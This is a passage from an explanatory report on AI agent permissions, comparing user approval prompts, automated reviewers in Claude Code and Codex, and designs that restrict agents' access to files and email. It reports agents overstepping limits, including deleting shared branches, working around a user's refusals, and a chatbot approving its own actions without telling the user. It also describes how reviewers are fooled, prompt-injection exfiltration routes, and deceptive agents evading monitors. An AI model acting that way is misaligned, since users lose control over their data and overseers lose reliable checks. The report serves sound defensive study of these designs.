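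The number of prompts probably explains only part of the gap, because Anthropic's testers caught about 17% even early in a session, far below 60%.

The share of bad requests may matter more. Yan's participants saw a bad request every two or three prompts, so they soon had reason to expect another, unlike a tester who had approved 40 harmless commands. Yan had also drawn attention to the problem before the day began, with a preliminary question about an assistant that decides to read private messages "which you didn't ask it to touch". His participants then met an assistant that did this, so they were probably more alert than ordinary users.

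The effect of a prompt's wording is difficult to separate from the effect of the kind of harm involved. Almost anyone can decide whether they want a $25 lounge pass, but judging a command requires working out what it will do to the files on a particular computer, and even a short command can do a lot. The testers may have read the text and missed the danger, whereas Yan's participants hardly needed to interpret theirs.

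The two groups also had different jobs. Yan told participants that their task was "to make decisions as it acts", so responding to prompts was all they had to do. For a programmer trying to finish some code, a prompt is an interruption. Agents are supposed to save people from supervising every step, so real users will usually be more like the programmer.

An email agent at home would combine features of both studies. Its prompts could be as plain as Yan's, and its users would understand the harm if it sent a bank statement to a stranger. But harmful requests would be rare, as they were for Anthropic's testers, and the user would probably be busy with something else. Neither study tested that combination, but 60% looks optimistic for an email agent and 13.6% may be too pessimistic.

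### Private data

Yan's study is more useful for the dispute over default access because two of its actions involved only reading. The assistant asked to read private messages and, to help with a travel budget, recent bank transactions. The table shows how many people approved each prompt they saw.

| Request | Ask every time | Automated review | Standing rules, for those who chose "ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
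| Read private messages | 12 of 34 (35%) | 19 of 44 (43%) | 17 of 23 (74%) |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 of 34 (35%) | 18 of 44 (41%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 7 of 34 (21%) | 13 of 44 (30%) | 15 of 31 (48%) |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 12 of 34 (35%) | 16 of 44 (36%) | 17 of 29 (59%) |

People in the ask-every-time group were as willing to let the assistant read their messages as to let it delete a work record, but they were more reluctant to let it post publicly about their travel. These differences are uncertain with so few participants, but nothing suggests that they treated reading as a greater threat than acting.

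The standing-rules column leaves out the 12 of 35 people who had already chosen "never" (ten people) or "allow" (two people) for private information. If we include them, the assistant read private messages for 19 of the 35 (54%) and bank transactions for 17 (49%).

Of these 35 participants, 23 chose "ask", although "never" would not have interfered with any of the day's tasks, since none required the assistant to access information in that category. But participants couldn't know what the assistant would need, and outside a simulation they would often have been right to keep the option open, because an email assistant that can never read private messages is nearly useless.

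Software practitioners express much firmer views. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 58.9% said they would never grant an agent access to email or other personal information, and 61.7% said the same about sensitive data. But 98.1% were more willing to grant access if it was read-only. These answers are consistent if respondents had a coding agent's usual work in mind. Reading a project's files seems safe because the main danger is that the agent will change or delete something, whereas an agent can do harm just by reading a mailbox.

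Many of the practitioners could be strict because they can use a coding agent without giving it their email. Someone who installs an assistant to manage their mail has to give it access. The survey therefore shows that many practitioners consider personal data off limits for the agents they use at work, but not how they would respond if an assistant needed that data to do something they wanted.

People also sometimes approve specific requests that go against limits they set earlier. Before the simulation, Yan asked everyone whether an assistant should do certain kinds of things automatically, ask first or never do them. People in the standing-rules group later saw 56 prompts for unrequested actions they had answered "never" about, because their rule for the category was "ask". They approved 24 of them. Some may have changed their minds for good reasons, since a request to read bank transactions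 can seem more reasonable when the assistant is preparing a budget. Others may have given in because the assistant was waiting. Saying in advance that they would never allow something is therefore weak evidence that people will refuse it.

Some permission systems try to learn what a user wants from earlier answers so that they can stop asking. Salerno and colleagues warn that if people clicked "allow" because they were tired or had a deadline, such a system would mistake those clicks for a preference. After 50 hurried approvals to open attachments, an agent might open the next one, perhaps a medical report, without asking.

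### When an agent keeps going after a refusal

Refusing requests carefully may not be enough to protect users either. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that he had refused several requests while debugging with OpenAI's Codex in a mode where it was supposed to ask for permission. After a while the agent stopped asking but kept working, and he felt that it had found a way around what he had refused. He couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the limits he had meant to set.

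Agents are designed to look for another route when one is blocked, and often the user wants them to. If a user refuses to let an agent delete a folder, it may be able to finish the job by moving the folder instead. But "deny" can mean "don't do it this way" or "don't do this at all", and the user clicks the same button for both. A user who refuses to let an assistant open a bank statement might object to it opening that file, or might not want it to know their balance. If they wanted to keep the balance private, the refusal fails when the assistant finds the same figure in an email from the bank.

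## Can automated review replace the user's approval?

Automated review can mostly replace the user's approval of a coding agent's commands. It interrupts people far less than prompts do, and the available comparisons suggest that it stops more harmful commands than people who are used to clicking "approve". The case is weaker for an agent that reads email. Companies built these reviewers mainly to stop actions that destroy something or send it out, and an agent can invade someone's privacy without doing either.

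### How auto mode decides

In a case that Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a developer asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches", meaning unused parallel copies of a project's code. The agent listed the branches on a shared server and tried to delete them, although the developer may have meant only the ones on their own computer. Anthropic's documentation describes the fixed sequence of steps that a command like this goes through in auto mode.

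1. Claude Code looks for a standing rule. A "deny" rule stops the command, an "ask" rule brings up a prompt, and a narrow "allow" rule normally lets the command run. Auto mode suspends very broad "allow" rules, such as one covering every Python program.
2. If no rule applies, the agent can read files, and can edit most files inside the project folder, without review. The first time it uses its file tools to read something outside that folder, the user sees a prompt and can allow or block all such reads from then on.
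3. Nearly everything else goes to a reviewing model, normally Claude Sonnet 5. This includes most commands and web requests.
4. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, or asks the user.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to showing prompts. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in question.

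The attempt to delete the branches reaches the reviewer at step 3. The reviewer receives the user's messages, the project's written instructions and the agent's earlier commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. Anthropic withheld the explanations so that the agent couldn't use them to get an action approved, and the contents so that an attacker's hidden instructions couldn't reach the reviewer. As a result, the reviewer sometimes can't determine where a detail came from. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a job using a number the user never mentioned, the reviewer can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or made it up. A separate scanner checks incoming content for injected instructions and warns the agent about them.

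The reviewer works in two stages. The first gives only a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reviews the same material and reasons before deciding. In Anthropic's tests in March 2026, adding the second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% of ordinary actions to 0.4%, but raised the share of real overreach that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

Anthropic's configuration guide describes how the reviewer ranks its rules. Some blocks are absolute, including the built-in one against sending private data to outsiders, and the user can't lift them by asking. Others cover destructive actions that a user might want. A listed exception or a user message describing the exact action can lift those. For example, the agent may overwrite a project's shared history if the user directly tells it to, but not if the user only says "Clean up the repo". By this standard the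 reviewer should block the deletion of the branches, since the request was vague and the damage could be permanent.

Users can also set limits in the chat. If someone writes "don't push", meaning don't upload the changes, the reviewer treats the message as a reason to block the upload. But Claude Code doesn't store the message as a rule, so the limit, unlike a "deny" rule, can vanish when the software condenses a long conversation. Summer Yue lost her instruction to OpenClaw in the same way.

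Auto mode began as an opt-in preview. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned that it might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous, and recommended using it in isolated environments. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and later versions extended this to every plan. In the last week of October, Anthropic began making auto mode the default in most of its other Claude apps, again on Pro, Max and Team. Claude Code users who had already chosen another mode kept it, though some were asked once whether to switch.

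### Codex reviews what leaves the sandbox

OpenAI released its equivalent, Auto-review, in April 2026. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area in which it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run commands without network access. The reviewer checks only requests to go beyond those limits. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative count from inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 720 needed to leave the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of these and refused seven. Codex found a safer route in four of the seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three, whereas manual approval would have required 720 prompts.

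The automated reviewer's 99% approval rate is as hard to interpret as people's 97% rate. Trębacz and colleagues therefore also tested the reviewer on invented cases of overreach, and it refused 90.3% of them.

The table compares the two systems, using OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for Codex, and Anthropic's equivalent.

| | Auto mode in Claude Code | Auto-review in Codex |
|---|---|---|
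| What the reviewer examines | Most actions other than reading and editing in the project folder | Actions that need to leave the sandbox or otherwise require approval |
| The agent's explanations | Withheld | Included, except for its private reasoning |
| Contents of files and web pages | Withheld | Included where relevant |
| Repeated blocks | Prompts return after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Codex stops the current turn after 3 in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
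| If the user disagrees | They can let the agent retry, or state their approval in the chat | They can approve that exact action for one retry, which the reviewer checks again |

Codex's reviewer has more information. It could check whether a job number came from a real search, and it can look things up itself. But it can also see text written by an attacker and the agent's own account of why an action is fine. Anthropic tried giving its reviewer both kinds of material and found that this made it worse at catching real overreach. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect a system of this kind ever to offer firm guarantees.

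### Flagged sessions and injected instructions

Besides its experiment with 1,053 testers, Anthropic compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded how severe any harm was, from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for it. A severity score of 7 meant damage such as deleting records from a live database. Harm that scored 7 or higher and that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

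These percentages are hard to interpret because they are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose, using invented counts, that 63 sessions went badly wrong under each system. If the monitoring flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because long unattended runs trigger more flags, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though auto mode had prevented nothing. Only figures for all sessions could rule out something similar.

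The grading may also favour auto mode. The grading model classified each action by whether the user had asked for it, much as the reviewer does before the action runs. If both models classify actions the same way when a request is vague, auto mode would already have blocked most of what the grader counted as unrequested, and the grader would miss much of what auto mode wrongly allowed.

Auto mode was also still opt-in that spring, and the users who chose it may have been more experienced, or may have used it only for work where little could go wrong. Other differences could make manual approval look better. For example, auto mode sessions can run longer without interruption, so each one may have given the agent more chances to cause harm. The figures are decent evidence that auto mode does no worse than people's usual manual approval, but weak evidence that it more than halves the harm.

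Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review. With the reviewers and other restrictions turned off, the rates were 0.09% for Claude and 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude resisted nearly every attack without a reviewer, so auto mode had little room to improve the result. The Codex result is better evidence that outside checks help, since Auto-review and the sandbox together cut successful attacks by about two-thirds. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the comparison.

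### Who checks the reviewer?

The day after Anthropic announced the new default, Simon Willison accepted that automated review was better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he pointed out that it had still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection. Some of Anthropic's evidence does come from an outside company, the British AI safety firm Apollo Research, which attacked auto mode with synthetic cases. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer in response, and Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The reviewer then caught about half of the attacks it had missed before, and missed about 2% of those it had caught. Overall, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

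Anthropic arranged these tests and published the results itself, so they only partly meet Willison's request. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) worked independently of Anthropic. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, they tested three products' reviewers with requests that didn't state the limits of the user's permission, and found many more misses than Anthropic or OpenAI had reported.

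Anthropic's own results point to the same weakness. Its 17% miss rate comes from 52 real cases of overreach by agents its employees were using. That is about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For example, when a user asked the agent to tidy up a proposed change, the reviewer treated that as permission to overwrite the shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. In March it concluded that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who examines every prompt carefully.

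Willison also described an attack that he thought no version of auto mode could stop. An agent follows a software package's instructions to run an ordinary-looking helper program before testing the code, and the helper secretly sends the user's data away. The automated reviewer would see nothing suspicious in the command. A person reading a permission prompt would probably approve it too, so the example doesn't support bringing the prompts back. Willison took it as a reason to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

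Another objection is that users can't see why the automated reviewer decided as it did. When auto mode blocks something, the agent usually gets only the name of a rule, such as "Data Exfiltration", though Claude Code lists the blocked actions and users can print the full text of the rules. An approved command just runs, so the user doesn't learn how close it came to being blocked. But a person who clicks "approve" doesn't normally record a reason either, and a company can test a reviewer on thousands of past cases, which it can't do with a user. Opacity matters more after something has gone wrong. Someone can ask a user who approved a command what they thought it meant, but if a model approved it, the user may not even know there was a decision to question.

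The reviewer and the agent may also make the same mistakes. Both are language models, often from the same company, and may misread a vague request in the same way. Withholding the agent's explanations helps because the reviewer can't adopt the agent's reasoning, but it can still reach the same wrong conclusion independently. The misjudged consent in Anthropic's tests looks like an error that an eager agent would also make. An agent that hides its intentions would be more worrying. Trębacz and colleagues warn that such an agent could make a harmful request look harmless, or do harm inside the sandbox, where Auto-review never examines it. People can be deceived too, but they are less likely to make the same mistakes as the agent. Even so, people in the tester experiment caught hardly any of the commands that auto mode missed.

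### Predicting what this user would allow

Auto mode applies roughly the same standard of danger to everyone, even though one person would happily let an assistant read their bank statements and another would be appalled. Some researchers have therefore tried to predict how each user would answer a permission prompt.

In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017) studied permission decisions on Android phones. The 131 participants used the phones for an average of 32 days and were occasionally asked whether they would have allowed an app's recent use of their data. They would have blocked 60% of these uses. Asking once for each app and type of data, and then reusing the answer, would have matched their wishes 84% of the time.

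The researchers then trained a model on people's past answers, whether the app was visible on the screen, and habits such as how they locked their phones. The model gave a confidence score with each predicted answer, so the phone needed to show a prompt only when confidence was low. Its predictions were correct up to 96.8% of the time. By this measure, a phone using the model could follow its owner's wishes more closely than one that asks once, and interrupt them less.

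Agents make prediction harder because they handle many more kinds of data. Wijesekera and colleagues covered ten permissions, while Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, used 142 data types, from music preferences to passport numbers. They analysed answers from 203 people in the United States who imagined training a personal assistant. For each piece of data the assistant would share with a tool, such as a travel booking service, participants could choose "always", "never", or a yes or no for that occasion only.

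To predict a person's answers, Wu and colleagues gave a language model that person's age group, education, sex, attitudes to AI and privacy, and past decisions. They added predictions based on people who had answered similarly.

| What the model knew about a person's past decisions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.9% |
| Decisions from 1 to 4 requests | 77.7% |
| All available decisions, from 4 to 16 requests | 85.1% |

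A program that allowed everything would have scored slightly higher than the first figure, because about 69% of the answers in the data were "always", though it would also have shared everything people wanted to keep private. A new user's age and general views on privacy are therefore a poor guide to what they would allow. A handful of their real decisions helps much more, which suggests that a system of this kind would still have to ask questions at first.

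Even with all the decisions available, the model would have shared 15.2% of what people had said never to share. Its most confident predictions were 94.4% accurate, but they covered only about a quarter of the requests, and the user would have had to answer the rest.

Wu and colleagues also tested the model only on "always" and "never" answers. When a task needed the data, participants gave one of those answers less than half the time, and otherwise wanted the assistant to ask again. The accuracy figures therefore apply to cases where people had already decided.

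Participants' preferences varied a great deal. They chose "always" for 55.6% of requests about entertainment but only 22.2% of those about finance. When an email tool requested data for a work task, they chose "always" 27.7% of the time and "never" 10.4%, and wanted the assistant to ask again in the remaining 62%. They largely agreed about sharing their music history, but not about bank details, passports or account passwords. Other people's answers are therefore least helpful for predicting choices about the data that could do most harm. Some individuals were also hard to predict. The model was right only 49% of the time about one participant, who shared freely for travel and health but mostly refused for finance and shopping.

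A model that learns from people's answers also learns their mistakes, as Salerno and colleagues warned. In a study by Wu and colleagues, participants agreed to share data about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed the task required it. Even an accurate model predicts only what a person would click, which may differ from what they would want if they understood the request.

### From commands to email

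Automated review replaces the user's approval of an agent's actions, but not the user's permission for the agent to access data. OpenAI describes Auto-review as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", so users still have to decide whether to connect a mailbox.

Once they have connected it, the outcome depends on the setting for each tool, such as the mail search tool. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* lists what each setting does.

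| Setting for a tool | Manual mode | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Always allow | Runs | Runs without review, unless the tool is marked as destructive |
| Needs approval | Asks the user | Runs unless the reviewer flags it |
| Always ask | Asks the user | Asks the user |
| Blocked | Refuses | Refuses |

In auto mode, "Needs approval" no longer means the user approves each request. Someone who chose that setting for their email in the spring, expecting to see every request, may now see hardly any.

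The evidence from coding agents applies best to sending messages and files. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish a report on a public website after an upload to an internal drive failed, and auto mode blocked it. An agent that forwards a bank statement to a stranger is making a similar mistake. But a coding agent rarely has a good reason to send private material to an unfamiliar address, whereas an email assistant may have one whenever a new customer or a new doctor writes. The reviewer would therefore probably raise more false alarms or miss more mistakes than it does with code. Requests about email also tend to be vague. A user who writes "Deal with my inbox" hasn't specified much about what they agree to, and misjudging consent is already the reviewer's main weakness.

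There is much less evidence about how well automated review handles reading. Claude Code lets most reading through without review, so its miss rates are for other actions. On Anthropic's severity scale, leaking a company's entire source code scores 10 and a reversible change in the user's own workspace scores 0. An agent that opened a letter about a biopsy while looking for a flight confirmation would damage nothing and might well score close to 0, although nobody could undo the reading.

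A reviewer could still catch some of this from the command alone. If the user asked for a flight confirmation and the agent searches the mailbox for "biopsy", the mismatch is obvious. A command that opens one particular message is much harder to judge, because the answer depends on what the message contains. If the system shows the reviewer the contents, a second model has read the message. In the Claude apps, the reviewer can see the latest screenshot when the agent is using a browser or the user's computer. Anthropic may then store the image along with the reviewer's decision. A company that checked its agent's reading more closely might therefore end up collecting more private data.

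A model that predicts preferences fits this problem better in principle, because Wu and colleagues studied data sharing rather than damage. But their participants decided whether to pass a named item, such as a passport number, to a tool, and an agent often can't name what an email contains until it has read it.

Anthropic advises users to watch the work closely, or switch back to manual approval, when it involves money, important files or messages sent in their name. Users can also set the tool that sends email to "Always ask", an option Anthropic is introducing gradually. This setting works for sending because the user can check the recipient and the text. It is less dependable for reading because it covers only the selected tool, and Claude may be able to get the same information through another tool without asking.

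## Can agents be given less access so that they need to ask less often?

Agents can be given less access so that they ask less often, though this is easier with files than with email. An agent that can reach only what a task requires, or make only changes that the user can undo, has fewer dangerous steps to ask about. In one test, a design of this kind more than halved the prompts, and the agent still finished as many tasks. A mailbox is harder to divide up than a disk because the agent has to search it to find anything, and nobody can take back a sent message.

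### Access that comes with the user's own choice

Someone who presses a camera button wants a photo, so a dialog asking whether the app may use the camera seems pointless. In *User-Driven Access Control* (2012), Roesner, Kohno and colleagues argued that such prompts teach people to ignore prompts, because they appear just after the user has decided. They proposed that the operating system treat the press itself as permission.

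In their design, the operating system supplies the button and the app reserves space for it. A trusted program controls the camera and lets the app take a picture only after the user actually presses the button. The app can't draw over the button, which stays inactive until it has been fully visible in one place for at least 200 milliseconds, so the app can't move it under a finger about to tap something else. A fake button doesn't give the app access to the camera, because only the trusted program can grant it. In two user studies, with 139 and 186 participants, this design matched people's expectations better than the systems of the time did.

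macOS already works this way when a user picks a document in the File Open dialog. The equivalent for email would be a button beside each message that hands that message to the agent. A user who wanted to forward a flight confirmation would find it, press the button and name the recipient. The agent would see one message, and no prompt would appear. But the user would have done the searching, which was most of the errand. The design suits requests about something already on the screen, such as "summarise this", and is little help with "find".

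It also doesn't control what a program does with the data afterwards. Roesner and colleagues did not address leaks in their work, since an app that holds a user's data can send it over the network. An agent that received a single medical letter this way could still forward it to the wrong person.

### Permission for one task

Roesner and colleagues also let a spoken command, such as "Take a picture", grant access. A request typed to an agent could grant access in the same way, but software would first have to work out what the request covers.

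*Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes PAuth, a system that gives agents less access so that they need to ask less often. OAuth is the usual standard for linking an app to an online account. Under OAuth, a bank can ask the user only whether the agent may make transfers in general, and the user has to agree or abandon the task. PAuth works out which operations a request implies and allows only those. If the user asks the agent to pay a plumber $100, the agent can make only that payment, and it has no permission left when it finishes. The bank doesn't need to show a prompt, because the user already authorised the payment by asking for it.

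In the flight confirmation example, the user's request would let the agent search for airline messages and send one email to the user's sister. A hidden instruction to forward a bank statement would fail even if it fooled the model, because the request doesn't call for sending one.

Permissions this narrow are more practical for agents than for people. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) points out that organisations give employees permissions by role because nobody could set up new ones for every task. But an agent's task arrives as text, so software can calculate the permissions when the work begins. An agent can't misuse a password it never receives, however capable it becomes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly advises developers to tie permissions to the current task rather than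 to a lasting identity for the agent.

The difficulty is deciding where a task ends. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that requests can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may lead the system to grant more access than the user intended. A request to "deal with my inbox" seems to cover every message in it. The review recommends measuring how many attacks such systems stop, how often they refuse legitimate actions, and how much work they create for users.

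The same review lists several places to set a limit. One that helps with searching is the tool's output, since a system can restrict how much of it reaches the model. A mail service could search the whole mailbox but hand over only messages from airlines, so the agent would never see a doctor's letter that contained the word "flight". But the agent would also miss a confirmation from a travel agency.

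Even a well-chosen limit on access soon blocks tasks the user wants done. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes an agent that needs only read access to one software project to summarise its open issues. The next task, fixing a failed build, requires write access, and the one after may involve another project. If the user approves each change, they face more prompts. If software approves the changes, the user relies on a model's interpretation of the request, as with automated review. People who find both options tiresome tend to grant too much access. The same paper cites an analysis of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, which found that 99.8% had more access than they needed.

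As a compromise, *AC4A* (2026) lets the user write a request in ordinary language, such as access to the calendar for July, and a model drafts a permission for the user to check. If the agent later needs access it doesn't have, the system displays what is missing. But permissions can accumulate and overlap. If two cover the same October appointments, the agent may still have access after the user removes one, and the user has to notice this.

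Timing matters too, because an agent may act some time after it receives approval. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 security advisories about three agent products. In 12 of them, the approval never covered what the agent did. In the other five, the approval remained in force after the facts it depended on had changed. An email agent could make the same mistake if the user approved a message to their sister, then changed their mind while the agent was still preparing it. Santos-Grueiro proposes checking authorisation when the agent's action takes effect.

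### Approvals that cover only so much

People who are tired of prompts often click "Always allow", which usually covers a whole tool. Someone who does this to let an agent email a brochure has also approved every later email, with any attachment, to anyone. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, a program that sits between an agent and its tools and puts limits on such approvals.

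When the agent first tries to email the brochure, ConLeash offers options that restrict both the files it may attach and the people it may send them to. ConLeash then describes each later step in four parts:

- where the data comes from
- where it goes
- whether it is sensitive
- what the step does, such as read, write or delete

A step runs without a prompt only if all four parts of its description fall within something the user has approved. Approval to search a sales folder therefore covers another search there, but searching the whole home directory or trying to delete a file in the sales folder triggers a new prompt. A language model writes the description, but fixed rules determine whether the step needs a prompt.

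Li and colleagues tested ConLeash on 50 recorded sessions from six developers, containing 1,435 tool calls. They judged that 291 of those calls went beyond what the developer had approved. ConLeash flagged 278 of them, while Claude Code's auto mode stopped six. The comparison favours ConLeash because the researchers labelled the calls using ConLeash's own definition of a boundary. Auto mode looks for dangerous actions, and many of the 291 calls may have been harmless. Li and colleagues accept that the two systems solve different problems. A fifth of all calls crossed a boundary, so a system that asked about each crossing would still ask quite often.

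They also ran a study with 16 people, nine of whom used AI agents daily. Each participant did three tasks with ConLeash and three with ordinary "Allow", "Deny" and "Always allow" buttons.

| | Ordinary buttons | ConLeash |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions where people chose "Always allow" | 13.3% | 46.3% |
| What that choice covered | The whole tool | Only the limits shown |

With ConLeash, 41.9% of tool calls went ahead without a prompt because an earlier approval covered them. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred it, and one had no preference.

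This is good evidence that people will use limits when a dialog offers them. It is weaker evidence of safety, because the results show which options people chose and liked, not whether they refused a harmful request when prompted again. Before the study, 13 of the 16 participants said they used "Always allow" just to get rid of prompts, yet when shown the ordinary buttons, they chose it for only 13.3% of decisions. They may have been more careful than usual because researchers were watching.

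ConLeash also slows the agent down. The model took an average of 4.69 seconds to describe each step, which would add nearly half a minute to the six-step flight errand, although storing descriptions in advance could remove most of the delay. It can't handle some sensible limits, such as "allow for today" or a rule that treats colleagues' email addresses differently from outsiders'. This approach also works better for folders than for mailboxes. A sales folder contains mostly sales documents, but an ordinary inbox mixes flight confirmations with medical results, and few people sort their mail well enough to base an agent's permissions on it.

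### Rules about where data may go

A system can instead let the agent read widely but restrict where it can send the data. In ConLeash, a user can write a rule such as "never send files outside /project/ to external recipients". ConLeash marks data from sensitive places, and the mark stays with the data when the agent copies or compresses it. If the agent then tries to email the compressed file to an outsider, ConLeash blocks the email without asking the user, regardless of what they have approved before.

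This works well against theft by prompt injection. Even if the model followed instructions in a fake flight confirmation, the bank statement would still carry its mark, so the email would not go out. The user could still ask the agent for their balance, because the answer would stay on their screen.

Study participants wrote 48 such rules, and ConLeash enforced 45 correctly. The other three, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague. ConLeash was less reliable in tests on prepared sequences of tool calls. When the agent used one service, ConLeash blocked 86.4% of the sequences that broke a rule. When the agent used several, it blocked 73.9%.

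A strict rule against sending out private data would block much of an email assistant's work, because nearly everything in a mailbox is private and most of the work consists of sending some of it to somebody. The rule would stop the agent from forwarding a ticket to the user's sister, for example. The user could make an exception for her, but would need another for each new doctor, customer or plumber, so the agent would again have to ask often. A cautious system also has to mark a whole reply as sensitive if the agent drafted it after reading a sensitive message, even if the reply says only "Thursday is fine".

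Such rules also don't stop the agent's maker from receiving the user's email. ConLeash treats the agent's working memory as separate from the internet, even if the model runs on a company's servers.

### Changes that wait for review

An agent can also do the whole job on a provisional copy of the files. Zhong and colleagues, who collected the 290 reports of damaged and leaked files, designed a filesystem, YoloFS, for this. A filesystem is the part of an operating system that stores and retrieves files, so it can record what a command does to them even if the command looks harmless.

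YoloFS has three mechanisms:

1. **Holding changes back.** When the agent edits, deletes or renames a file, YoloFS records the change separately and leaves the original alone. The agent sees the new version and can keep working. At the end, the user reviews the changes and accepts or discards them. The agent can't accept its own.
2. **Going back.** YoloFS saves the state after each command and shows the agent which files changed. If the agent sees that something went wrong, it can return to an earlier state and try another way.
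3. **Asking about sensitive files.** The user can allow, refuse or limit access for each folder. If the agent reaches for something that no rule covers, YoloFS pauses it and asks. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS refuses.

Reading a file requires permission in advance because no later review can undo it. The YoloFS prompt also comes at a better moment than an ordinary prompt to approve a command. Suppose an agent builds a program that includes a malicious component. A coding agent would normally ask whether to run the build command, which looks routine. YoloFS lets the build start, then asks when the component tries to open the user's login key, and the prompt names the file. Most users who had asked only for a build would find that request odd.

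Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which an ordinary command did hidden damage, such as a code-checking tool that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, the agent caused the damage in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the remaining three, it treated the changes as part of the job, and YoloFS held them for review. The researchers count these three as correctable, which assumes that a user would spot what the agent had missed, but no users took part in the test. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a deleted file was easier to notice than it would be among thousands.

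Claude Code completed 99% of 112 routine tasks with YoloFS and 98% without it, and YoloFS reduced the average number of prompts per task from 0.9 to 0.4. OpenAI's Codex, using its sandbox, completed every task and also averaged 0.4 prompts. A program approved every prompt, so the test measured how often the agents interrupted but not the quality of decisions.

An email service could copy part of this. It could keep deleted messages for a month, which would have saved Summer Yue's inbox from OpenClaw, and hold outgoing messages until the user had looked at them. But while an agent can keep working with a provisional file, it can't get a reply to an email that hasn't been sent, so an agent arranging a meeting would have to stop after its first message until the user came back. A non-refundable booking can't be made provisionally. A user who returns to 40 waiting drafts may also approve them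 as carelessly as they would 40 separate prompts.

The table applies the designs to one errand, finding a flight confirmation and forwarding it to a sister. The counts are illustrative because none of the researchers tested this errand.

| Design | Prompts before reading | Prompts before sending | Main cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own choice | 0 | 0 | Has to find the message |
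| Permission for one task | 0, or 1 to check the permission | 0 | The system may misjudge what the task covers |
| Limited approvals | 3 the first time, then 0 | 1 for each new recipient | Mail is hard to divide into safe and sensitive parts |
| Rules on where data may go | 0, as reading is unrestricted | 1, unless she is an exception | Blocks much of what an assistant is for |
| Changes held for review | 0, unless a separate rule covers reading | 1, at the review | The message waits |

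### What 21 proposals and five products leave out

Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposals from 2024 to 2026 that let individual users set an agent's permissions. Eight were peer-reviewed publications, 12 were preprints and one was an open-source program with no paper. The survey identifies three goals that run through this work:

- **Little effort.** Twelve proposals spare users from writing detailed rules. Six let them use ordinary language, five predict the rules from context, and one learns from a sample of the user's decisions.
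- **Precise rules.** Eleven define permissions in a formal language, so that a rule has one exact meaning.
- **Predictable enforcement.** Twelve enforce the rules with ordinary software or by asking the user, so the outcome doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

None of the 21 proposals fully combined low effort, predictable enforcement and precise rules. Of those that required little effort, five also had predictable enforcement and two others had precise rules.

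Michael and Roesner think a system could meet all three goals, since existing proposals combine them in pairs. But the goals are in some tension. Ordinary language is easy to use because it leaves out details that a precise rule needs. A language model usually translates the language into rules, and it can make mistakes. ConLeash, which is not among the 21, comes close to meeting all three goals. Its users write plain sentences and fixed rules make the decisions, but a model still translates each sentence and describes each step.

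Most of the proposals also don't clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. Six do, but two of those allow it only between sessions. In two others, the system learns new rules from the user's answers, and the user has no way to prevent or reverse the change. None of the proposals includes a mathematical proof that its enforcement works as intended, and six don't state what kind of attack or failure they are meant to prevent.

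The commercial agents did better on changing permissions but worse on nearly everything else. Michael and Roesner gave five of them access to a test Gmail account or a folder, assigned them tasks under each available setting, then withdrew the access and tried the tasks again.

| Agent | What Michael and Roesner found |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Asked about every action that a permission covered, with no way to approve in advance |
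| ChatGPT, agent mode | Had no permission settings for its remote browser, and opened Gmail freely |
| Claude chatbot | Sometimes approved actions itself under "Needs approval", without telling the user |
| Claude Cowork | Kept its access to a folder in old sessions, with no way to withdraw it in the app |
| Codex | Had a clear switch for automated review, off at first, but it applied to every tool in the session |

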